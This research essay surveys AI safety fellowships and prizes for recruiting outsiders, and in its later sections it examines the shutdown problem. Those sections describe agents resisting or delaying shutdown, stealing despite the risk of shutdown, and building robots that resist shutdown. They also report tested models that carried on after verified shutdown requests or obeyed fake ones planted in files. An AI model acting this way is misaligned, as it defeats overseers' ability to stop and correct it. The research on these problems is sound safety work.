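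That is a wide range, and former fellows who left the field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. The survey also took place within about a year of some fellowships, so it can't show how many fellows became long-term researchers.

MATS now reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". Earlier this year it reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025. The drop might mean recent fellows are less likely to stay, but it could equally come from a change in how MATS counts. The programme also has tracks in policy, biosecurity and founding organizations, so some of these people don't do alignment research.

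In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay independently estimated that about 80% of alumni from nine fellowships still worked in AI safety. He reviewed 647 profiles, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS, but had no formal definition of AI safety work and admits that he was "eyeballing it a bit". He could also count only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have returned to an earlier field, such as ecology, have less reason to mention one. Several of the nine fellowships are about policy or journalism.

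Clay found that only 12% of the alumni had attended another AI safety fellowship first, and took this as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual route. That may be true, but a computer science student at her first fellowship is new to the field without being an outsider in the sense used here.

The figures on education don't settle this either. Among the MATS alumni who replied in 2024, 40% had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD, but MATS didn't report the subjects. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then falling to 8% in summer 2026. But the percentages for that summer add up to only 75%, so much of the fall may be due to missing data.

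The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now runs for four months, several times a year, and Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that more than 80% of the first cohort wrote papers, so the programme may have become slightly less productive as it grew, though recent fellows have also had less time to publish.

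Anthropic doesn't require a PhD or machine learning experience, and has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics, though it doesn't report how many. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, so Marta would need to learn to code well. There is also a separate track in economics and policy. Larkin cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.

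More than a third of the fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety. The programme is partly a way to recruit staff, and Anthropic tells applicants that a good fit would be interested in a full-time role there. Fellows who get permanent jobs can continue their work after the fellowship funding ends. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows to work on safety elsewhere, but gives no number. Even the earliest fellows finished less than two years ago, so it is too early to know how many will stay in the field.

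Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra, a five-month fellowship that pays $8,400 a month. It is for people moving into AI safety full-time or founding organizations, and doesn't require experience in the field. Some 2023 PIBBSS fellows later joined Astra, which suggests it can serve as a second step for outsiders. Larkin gives no figures for Astra's alumni.

### What a residency adds

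Residents already know what they want to study, so the case for residencies depends less on mentors. A physicist with a theory of how training works can test it much faster if she can use a company's models and ask its engineers why a run failed.

Anthropic's residency lasts between six weeks and six months, which an established researcher could fit into a sabbatical. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year, in three intakes. One track includes help finding a job, another is for longer independent research, and a third can lead to starting an organization. Residents have to spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office, so a professor whose department allows the absence might be able to take part without moving her family.

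Nobody will know until 2029 how many people from OpenAI's Safety Fellowship became lasting researchers.

### Are there enough mentors?

The 120 fellows in MATS's summer 2026 cohort would need 1,200 to 1,440 hours of mentoring if each met a mentor alone for an hour a week. Group meetings reduce this, but mentoring still takes a lot of time from people who could be doing alignment research themselves. Nora and Dusan describe a "mentorship bottleneck" in the field and let some fellows work alone partly to get around it.

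MATS has evidence that there are more willing mentors than critics suppose. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. MATS was short of places for fellows at that point, which more money and staff could provide.

The number of mentors has also grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, more than four fellows per mentor. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It also moved to three cohorts a year, which it could hardly have done if mentors were still as scarce as in 2022.

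But someone who wants an assistant for the summer isn't necessarily a good mentor. In the 2024 survey, alumni got less from mentors who had little time or experience. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, and few people can have that much practice. Mentors for outsiders are probably even scarcer, because a researcher who can help a programmer debug an experiment may not know how to help a philosopher with an argument about deference.

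The most experienced fellows may need less help. One PIBBSS mentor said a project had gone about as well as possible "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance", while the fellow sent pages of mathematics and philosophy every week. If senior outsiders are this independent, mentors could support more of them. But this would also weaken the case for mentored fellowships, because a fellow who didn't need much guidance might have done nearly as well with a grant and a few introductions.

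### Whose questions do fellows work on?

A newcomer absorbs a mentor's opinions about what is worth doing. If a funder hires an economist for her unfamiliar point of view and she spends three months learning to think like an alignment researcher, the funder may end up with another conventional alignment researcher.

Several features of the large programmes push in this direction. MATS marks down research experience from distant fields. Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects, and the fellows choose among them and shape the details. MATS chooses mentors partly by asking experts which research directions are good. These experts hold a range of views, but all come from the AI safety field.

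In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg tagged projects and mentor streams from four fellowships (MATS, Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and SPAR) by theme in December 2026. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next generation of researchers should work on. Mentors mostly post their plans before any fellow arrives, so counting projects by theme gives a good record of what mentors want, but it doesn't show what a physicist or a lawyer would have proposed instead.

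PIBBSS exists largely to bring in different perspectives, so it is a better test. In 2023 it hosted work on ants and self-deception, but also projects on topics that alignment researchers had been discussing for years, such as Soto's project on decision theory. The next year, the result it singled out was in mechanistic interpretability. More recently the organization, now called PrincInt, advertised a postdoctoral position on the mathematics of interpretability, using methods such as renormalization, which physicists developed to study systems at different scales.

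Whether this counts as absorption depends on what funders wanted from outsiders. A physicist who applies renormalization to a neural network has kept her methods and adopted the field's question. That is a good result for a funder who thinks alignment researchers are asking the right questions with the wrong tools, but it won't help if the questions are wrong. PIBBSS remains open to that possibility, and its 2026 winter fellowship also invited applications from linguists, media scholars and other humanities researchers.

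The CAIS philosophers seem to have been more willing to argue with the field. Thornley's "There Are No Coherence Theorems" attacked a common argument that sufficiently capable agents must act as if they were maximizing some quantity. Gallow's "Instrumental Convergence?" examined the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power. Both papers challenge assumptions that a mentor might have told a newcomer to accept. It may have helped that the fellows were working among other philosophers, and that most of their visiting speakers were philosophers too.

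Some absorption is learning, though. The PIBBSS fellow who found that certain neuroscience tools don't work on AI models gave up part of an outsider's perspective because it was wrong. Shielding fellows from such discoveries would preserve their originality but waste their time. However, mentors can also be wrong, and three months is hardly long enough for a newcomer to tell who is mistaken.

### Who can leave for three months?

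A 23-year-old with no mortgage can move to Berkeley for the summer fairly easily. MATS found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which reflects their circumstances as well as their enthusiasm. Taking part would be harder for an associate professor of economics, who has students to supervise and perhaps children at school, and who would be taking direction from someone ten years younger.

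Fellowships can have drawbacks even for doctoral students. One MATS alumnus said that taking time away for work unrelated to the PhD had slightly hurt their relationship with their supervisor. Another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and somewhat less interested in the subject.

MATS normally expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, but it can reduce this to 20 for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities, and some mentors accept remote fellows. People who need a visa to come to the United States can't do the programme part-time there, though they can work remotely or from Britain. Funding has also improved. The winter 2027 programme offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and food, and $24,000 for computing. However, it starts in January, when most universities are teaching.

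PIBBSS has gone further towards attracting senior people. Its typical fellow in 2023 was near the end of a PhD or already a postdoc, and its organizers reported that the 2024 fellows were more experienced still. The 2023 schedule also suited academics unusually well, with six weeks of remote work followed by six weeks in Prague, all between mid-June and mid-September. A law professor like Weil could take part without missing any teaching. The new winter fellowship falls in term time, so a professor in Europe or North America would probably need leave to attend.

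## What changing field costs, and how much credit a programme can take

A professor who takes leave from her own field to work on alignment has to learn again which questions are open, which journals are likely to publish her answers and whom to ask when she gets stuck. An open prize pays her for the time this takes only if she wins, while a grant or fellowship pays for part of it.

Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave up his research on cold optical lattices in about 2001, after more than ten years. He told Physics Today (2024) that the decision was difficult because he had "inertia, funding, reputation, and knew the people in the field". Another physicist in the article wondered how tolerant his colleagues and university would have been if his own changes of direction hadn't worked. Magazines seldom interview people whose changes failed, so studies that follow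 large numbers of scientists are a better guide, though most of the relevant ones are about biomedicine.

### The price of a small move

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research. Scientists can carry on roughly as before by proposing their own projects in the NIH's open competitions, or move towards a topic the NIH wants studied by applying for money it has set aside for that topic.

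If scientists lost nothing by moving, they would enter whichever competition paid better until the expected reward was the same in both. If the targeted calls keep paying more, the gap shows how much extra reward scientists need to move. Myers measured how far applicants moved by comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It scores two documents as similar when both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere.

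Myers found that a scientist would want about four times as much expected funding to move by one standard deviation, a measure of how much proposals typically vary in their similarity to past work. This is a small move, well short of changing field. An example in the online appendix is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. One standard deviation seems to be roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in the same species next and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

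Myers also looked at who applied, using 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a targeted call. On average, the chance that a scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. A one-standard-deviation increase in a scientist's similarity to the topic raised that chance by three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the money on offer, depending on how he set up the model. The effect was concentrated among the scientists closest to the topic. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

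Moving from philosophy to alignment is surely a much bigger step than moving between two monkey vaccines. If each additional standard deviation multiplied the funding needed by four, two would take 16 times the usual funding and three would take 64. These figures are only extrapolations, though, because everyone in Myers's data was applying for biomedical money.

An alignment funder may also need only ten philosophers out of many thousands, and it can look for those who, like Marta, are already curious. The fourfold figure therefore probably overstates what the first few recruits would cost, but it is a better guide to the cost of recruiting hundreds.

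Distance may not explain all of the premium. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and a topic may be neglected because scientists find it dull or risky. Part of the extra money would then compensate them for working on something they dislike. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the grants' higher cost.

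Alignment funders should write questions that are close to what outsiders already work on. For example, the Alignment Project's grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris let them go on studying information. Myers's evidence suggests that a call for work like theirs would attract more economists than a call offering more money for work on corrigibility in general.

### What happens to the work

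Money may persuade a researcher to change fields without making her good at the new subject. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill and colleagues found that the further new work departs from what the same researchers did before, the less impact it tends to have. They call this decline the pivot penalty.

An anonymous evaluator, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data behind an earlier version of the paper but suggested that the rewards of a pivot might arrive later than those of ordinary work. The evaluator also questioned the paper's use of journals instead of fields in its analysis, and thought the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention.

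If Marta switches from writing for philosophy journals to writing for machine-learning conferences, a measure based on where research appears would record a large move, even if her argument about deference had barely changed. A newcomer's paper can also get few citations because nobody in the field has heard of her, which is bad for her career but doesn't make the paper wrong.

*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* provides similar evidence from biomedicine. It compares researchers with themselves at other points in their careers, so the result doesn't simply reflect better scientists choosing to specialize. When a researcher was one standard deviation more specialized, her papers had 25.7% more citation impact. The advantage shrank with experience but never became a disadvantage. A senior professor who broadens her research may therefore lose less than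 a postdoc would, and the professor also has a salary to fall back on.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) covers people who change discipline when they apply for a PhD, before they have much of a reputation to lose. Admissions committees were less likely to accept them. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. This is discouraging for a funder who would accept weaker results from outsiders on average in return for a better chance of exceptional work.

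This seems to conflict with Jeppesen and Lakhani's finding that people whose field was further from a problem did better on InnoCentive. But InnoCentive's solvers spent a few dozen hours applying what they already knew to somebody else's problem, without changing career, whereas a new doctoral student has to become a specialist in the second subject. If that difference explains the results, funders should prefer to pay a statistician to apply her methods to alignment rather than to retrain as an interpretability researcher.

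The doctoral study's findings on mentors are more encouraging. Applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline faced an admission penalty about three quarters smaller, although the evidence is only suggestive. A fellowship can help an outsider get such a recommendation, which money alone can't do. However, applicants with one had probably already done some work in the field, so the letter itself may explain only part of the difference. The finding also concerns admission, which is easier than finishing the doctorate.

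### A small field that changes quickly

Some of these costs are smaller in alignment than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a biologist who changes topic may need a different one. Marta needs a library and perhaps an AI subscription. Alignment is also small enough that a newcomer can meet a good share of the people who matter in one summer, as PIBBSS fellows did.

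Knowledge of alignment can also go out of date quickly, at least on the experimental side. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers researchers' careers during the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Those who stuck closely to their earlier work kept publishing but lost impact, which the paper calls a rigidity penalty. The further researchers moved from their old topics, the greater their impact, but most moved only a moderate distance.

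This is nearly the reverse of the biomedical result. When a new method makes everyone's experience less valuable, a newcomer has less to catch up on. Weak-to-strong generalization may be an example. In the spring of 2024, nobody had publicly worked on its experimental setup for more than a few months, so a good statistician could start almost level with the specialists.

But researchers who moved towards deep learning were taking up a method that was spreading through their subject and had a rapidly growing audience, whereas a philosopher who moves into corrigibility joins a handful of people. Conceptual work also stays relevant for longer. A counterexample from ten years ago may still defeat the philosopher's proposal, so she has to know about it. The biomedical studies are therefore probably a better guide to conceptual alignment research than to experiments on the latest models.

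The finding most likely to carry over to AI alignment is that a new topic's closeness to a researcher's existing work matters more than the money on offer. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, since they depend on equipment costs, citation habits and the NIH's rules.

### Years in which to fail

Most alignment programmes end within a year, which may be before a newcomer's work has recovered from the change of topic.

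*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied a much more patient funder, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organization. HHMI appoints biomedical scientists for five years and typically renews them at least once. Scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other money. HHMI gives detailed feedback, and it funds people rather than projects, so scientists can abandon an idea that isn't working. The NIH's standard grants pay for a defined project, typically for three to five years, and scientists who fail have a poor chance of renewal.

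The theory behind the study is that people will try an untested approach only if early failure doesn't ruin them and long-term success is well rewarded. Mario Capecchi took such a risk without protection from early failure. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It led to a Nobel Prize, but he later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed.

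Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI's appointees with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled those of HHMI appointees, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that HHMI's programme raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment.

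The flops make the result more believable. Scientists who take bigger risks should have more hits and more flops, but if HHMI had simply picked rising stars, there would be no obvious reason for them to start publishing more flops. The keywords on their papers also became more novel and changed more after the appointment, so they seem to have explored new topics.

Still, 96% is a suspiciously large effect. The blogger behind Nintil points out that before they were appointed, the 73 HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers on average as the 393 scientists in the comparison group. By the end of their careers, the ratio had risen to about 2.7. That smaller rise isn't directly comparable with the 96%, because career totals probably include papers from before the appointment. The best HHMI scientist finished with 144 top-1% papers, compared with 38 for the best scientist in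 the comparison group.

Azoulay and colleagues could adjust for publications, citations and funding, but not for whatever HHMI's panel noticed when it interviewed the candidates. Some of the 96% may therefore reflect whom HHMI chose rather than what the programme did for them. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that more money, the prestige of the appointment and better colleagues could also account for some of it.

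Even a much smaller effect would favour longer grants for outsiders. But HHMI's scientists already ran laboratories at their own universities and stayed within the life sciences, so they resemble a physicist with a permanent job more than they resemble Marta. Five years of support, then two more to wind down, would suit her very well, but a funder would take a much larger risk by backing someone with no record in the subject.

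### Eighty researchers or thirty

Selection makes it just as hard to judge a fellowship. Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows and 80 of them are still in the field two years after it ends. The organizers would report an 80% success rate, which is about what the larger alignment fellowships report. But if 50 of the 80 would have entered the field and stayed without any help, the programme has added 30 researchers.

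Those 30 are the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If each fellow costs $50,000, also an invented figure, the programme spends $5 million. The cost of each added researcher depends heavily on how many would have come anyway.

| Would have been in the field anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
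| 0 | 80 | $62,500 |
| 20 | 60 | About $83,000 |
| 50 | 30 | About $167,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $1 million |

If a funder guesses that 70 alumni would have entered alignment anyway and the true number is 75, that five-person error puts the cost per additional researcher off by half a million dollars. The guess matters most for programmes whose applicants were already committed to alignment. Counting alumni more carefully wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty is about what they would have done without the programme.

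Alumni figures can also make the wrong programme look better. Suppose a second fellowship, with the same budget, takes 100 philosophers and economists. After two years, 40 are still in the field, and only five would have been there without the fellowship. Its success rate is half the first programme's, but it has added 35 researchers, at about $143,000 each. If funders reward programmes for the share of alumni who stay, organizers will have a reason to pick applicants who would have entered the field anyway, and people from other fields will look like poor choices.

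A fellowship can also put people off alignment. If five of the 20 fellows who left would have stayed in the field without the fellowship, the first programme has added only 25 researchers, at $200,000 each.

The credit a programme can take also depends on whether its fellows fill jobs that others would have taken. Suppose an organization can afford one new researcher and hires a former fellow instead of an equally good applicant, who then goes into another field. The fellowship changed the fellow's career but did not make the field larger. This matters less if employers are short of good candidates and would otherwise have left the post empty.

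Several programmes can also claim the same person, as with Elliott Thornley. Suppose another philosopher wins a prize and then gets a fellowship. If either would have been enough to recruit her, removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero even though together they brought her in. If she needed both, the organisers of each can truthfully say she wouldn't be there without it, and a funder who adds up their claims will count her twice.

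Finally, a programme may only bring someone's arrival forward. A fellow who would have entered alignment three years later without it counts as an added researcher after two years, but not after three. Her extra years of work could still be worth funding because the field is changing so quickly.

### Finding out who would have come anyway

The easiest way to estimate how much credit a programme can take is to ask recipients what they would have done without it, as the COVID-19 Fast Grants programme did. But recipients have a reason to flatter their funder, and even honest ones may not know the answer.

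A better method is for a programme to rank its applicants, then compare what happens to the last 20 it accepted and the first 20 it turned down. The two groups should be similar in ability and, just as importantly, in how much they want to work on alignment. People who never applied would make a much worse comparison, because most of them never wanted to join the field.

The Alignment Project can already look for near misses among the 41 applicants who wrote full proposals but didn't get a grant. Some may have been far below the cutoff, so UK AISI would need to use the reviewers' scores to find the close cases. MATS would have more difficulty finding near misses, since each mentor ranks a different set of people and there is no single cutoff.

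Comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one shows a programme's effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants probably had other ways into the field, so the programme may well make less difference to them. Many of those it rejects will also join another fellowship, in which case the comparison measures what one programme adds when the others exist. A funder needs to know this before closing one fellowship, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if all of them closed.

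A lottery gives a cleaner estimate of a programme's effect. Suppose a programme has 200 finalists whom it can't confidently tell apart, and it fills its 100 places by lottery. Two years later, 80 of the winners and 50 of the losers are working in the field. Luck in the draw could explain some of that gap, but the programme's effect would very probably be between about 17 and 43 extra researchers per 100 places, which is precise enough to be useful. With 20 winners and 20 losers, roughly the scale of a PIBBSS cohort, the same percentages would give a range of about 2 to 58. A programme for outsiders might therefore need to combine several years of lotteries to get a useful estimate.

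Organizers may feel that a lottery means turning away better people on purpose. Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation for over 20 years, told its staff to fund only candidates of unquestioned excellence. In guidance that Nintil quotes, he advised them to draw the line before anyone they had to argue about. By his standard, the people in a lottery shouldn't get fellowships.

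Weaver's rule assumes that selectors can judge excellence accurately. MATS's applications only roughly predicted how mentors later rated the fellows, which suggests that the ranking of applicants near the cutoff is already partly luck. Choosing among those applicants by lottery would do the programme little harm. The programme could still let every mentor pick a first choice and draw lots only for the remaining places.

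Staggered cohorts are easier to defend, because nobody is rejected. A programme accepts 200 people and draws lots to decide who starts this January and who starts next January. For a year, it can compare those who have started with those who are waiting. But then the second group starts too, so the method can't show who would have been in the field two years later without the fellowship. Some people also can't wait a year, including Marta, whose contract would have run out.

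No alignment programme appears to have published any of these kinds of comparison. MATS has studied its selection process, but only among people it admitted. In 2028 someone could look up the roughly 480 people who applied to particular mentors in summer 2026 and got no offer, much as Clay looked up former fellows on LinkedIn. MATS could start now with people who narrowly missed the winter 2023–24 cohort, if it kept their names, because the two years have already passed for them.

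## Which outsiders' ideas lasted, and what paid for them

A funder who can't show how many researchers a programme added can still point to a good idea and claim to have helped. The programme may have found somebody who would otherwise have worked on something else, or it may only have paid for the work or rewarded work the researcher would have done anyway. The histories of a few ideas show how hard it can be to tell which of these happened, even when everybody involved has been open about the money.

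### Elliott Thornley and the shutdown problem

Thornley, a philosopher, won the largest prize from AI Alignment Awards, $16,000, for an entry on the shutdown problem. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes this as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because an agent with goals can usually achieve more of them by staying on.

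In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proved a version of this for agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley's theorems rest on weaker assumptions. He counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, so the theorems apply whether or not machines really want things. Under his assumptions, only an agent with no preference between running and shutting down is safe, because one that prefers to keep running will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed.

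Thornley then shows that such agents are rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it has no preference between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

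Patience makes an agent more willing to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

To escape this result, Thornley drops the assumption that a lack of preference must be an exact tie, which any small improvement would break. People often violate this assumption. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop improves the mint by adding chocolate chips. Thornley wants agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, however much better one of them is, while keeping their ordinary preferences between runs of the same length.

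*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the options at each one. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that the designers can still turn the agent off even though they failed to give it decent goals. But this works only if resisting makes the agent lose something it wants, in this case a paperclip.

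Researchers train such an agent by putting it in the same situation many times, without letting it remember its earlier choices, and cutting its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Its best policy is then to pick a length at random and do as well as it can in a run of that length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues got this to work in simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks and tested them on grids that weren't used in training. These agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm.

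A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen and Llama, on 500 questions in which they could give up something to make a late shutdown more likely. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing this from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. In theory, a fully trained agent would never do this, so the training only partly worked. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when delaying would have improved its score however long it ran before shutdown. It may have learned a cruder rule than intended, such as to avoid changing when shutdown happens.

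### Objections to Thornley's proposal

Thornley concedes that his agents can be reckless. For example, an agent might be able to earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, plus another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it a dollar richer than working would, whether or not it is shut down early, and it ignores how stealing affects its chance of earning the $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. That works for a $2 theft, but it is a poor answer if the agent has done something irreversible.

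An agent might also arrange in advance to keep running only if things go well. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot before a coin toss, and the robot will resist shutdown if the coin lands favourably. Building it raises the agent's average earnings in long runs from $2.50 to $3.33 and makes no difference in short ones, so the agent builds it. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. Thornley therefore expects the problem to be manageable as long as people keep such arrangements expensive.

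Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems show much danger. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it learns that they expect something terrible to happen otherwise. An agent that cares even moderately about people's wishes would take this as a reason to stop. The theorems therefore show a risk of catastrophe only if the agent is badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it, and Thorstad thinks that needs a separate argument. Thornley presents his proposal as a backup for cases where other attempts at alignment have failed. This answers part of the objection, but the backup is less useful if those cases are unlikely.

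Thorstad also thinks the backup makes an agent much less effective. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to extend the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button. Thornley's agent presses it half the time and so averages about 50 coins. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare an agent's coins only with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose.

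Thornley has a partial answer. Outside simple games, every action leaves some chance of both a short and a long run, so his agents choose whatever is best at each length instead of picking a length at random. They still won't give up anything to keep running, however much good they could do with the extra time. Thornley intended this, and whether it is worth losing that good depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

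Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on that in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and tested seven recent models, none of them trained by Thornley's method as far as the paper shows. When the models could check a request's signature, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. Some verified the request was genuine but carried on to finish the job.

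Without signatures, one model's failure rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 12% to 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, had the opposite fault of stopping for 26 of 32 fake ones hidden in files it was reading. Low failure rates in ordinary work support Thorstad's doubts, but they provide little evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had strong reasons to stay on.

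### Who can claim Thornley?

Thornley co-wrote all the experimental papers on his proposal, so they show that he has persuaded others to work on it with him, but not that anyone has adopted it independently. There are some signs of wider interest. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* grew out of a discussion of Sami Petersen's work, which was meant to complement Thornley's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses much the same three-part definition of the problem as Thornley and also argues for incomplete preferences. Thorstad calls Thornley's formulation a leading one. The idea passes the two-year test, although most of the people testing it are his collaborators.

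The prize and the CAIS fellowship may both have helped fund Elliott Thornley's theorems. The University of Oxford's profile, *Elliott Thornley*, lists a doctorate from 2019 to 2022, the CAIS fellowship in 2023 and a postdoctoral post at Oxford from 2023. AI Alignment Awards also announced its winners in 2023, so these dates don't show whether he wrote his entry before or during the fellowship. The Center for AI Safety's page, *Elliott Thornley*, lists the theorems as his research there. The published paper credits CAIS, AI Alignment Awards and the Forethought Foundation.

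CAIS has a stronger claim than the contest to have funded Thornley's work, because it offered fellows $60,000 and several months to write, whereas the contest paid $16,000 for a finished entry. It is less clear whether either programme brought him into the field. His earlier papers were mostly on population ethics, but he had also written with Carl Shulman about how much governments should spend on preventing catastrophes, so he was probably already close to the subject. He has since described himself in a comment as a philosopher who switched to AI safety full-time, but he didn't say there what prompted the switch. By October 2026 he was at the National University of Singapore and still working on shutdown, so he has stayed in the field.

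### A winning theorem that few people seem to use

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 in the same contest for a short proof about the same problem. He considered two demands that a designer might reasonably make of an agent. First, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should take the one with the better average result. Second, if one action gives a better result than another whether or not a shutdown happens, the agent should take that one, even if it changes the chance of shutdown. Snyder proved that no agent can always meet both demands without having circular preferences.

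This example, with invented numbers, has the same structure as his proof.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| D | 90% | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A scores higher with or without a shutdown. It must prefer B to C, because B has a better average at the same chance of shutdown. It must also prefer C to D for the first reason and D to A for the second, so its preferences are circular.

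Soares, who judged the entry, expected the result to be a useful tool because people can use it to check which demand a proposed solution gives up. This works well on Thornley's proposal. His agent ignores the probabilities and, in the simplest version, adds up the two scores, so it would choose C, with a total of 11, over B, with a total of 10, even though B's average is nearly five times as high. The proposal gives up the demand for sensible bets, which is also why the agent would steal $2 at the risk of losing $100.

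Snyder's theorem is therefore correct and relevant, but Thornley and Cullen and colleagues leave it out when they list earlier theorems about shutdown. Others may have used it without citing it, and it is narrower than Thornley's work, which came with a proposal that people could test. Thornley also had a fellowship and then a university post in which to turn a long contest entry into papers. The contest rewarded Snyder for a good proof, but prize money does little to bring a proof to other researchers' attention.

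### Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda

In 2018, Kosoy won a prize in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for an essay setting out her learning-theoretic agenda. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a system can do by learning from experience. One of its main tools is regret, the gap between the reward a learner gets and the reward it would have got if it had known from the start how its environment worked. For some learners, mathematicians can prove that regret stays below a limit. Kosoy wants similar proofs for AI systems that learn what people value.

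The usual proofs assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a machine has two levers, one that reliably pays $1 a day and another that either pays $2 a day or destroys the machine. The learner doesn't know which the second lever will do and can't find out by experiment without risking the machine, so no method of trial and error guarantees low regret. One of Kosoy's answers is to let the learner hand over control to a human adviser when it is unsure, and to prove that it will eventually do well with only limited help. This is a sensible approach, but the proofs apply to idealized learners that are very different from today's language models.

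After the final round, Kosoy said that without the prize she probably wouldn't have written the essay, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, but an overview seemed suitable for the contest. In hindsight, she thought the essay had been worth writing regardless of the prize. She also offered about four hours a week to mentor newcomers, especially those who wanted to work on the agenda.

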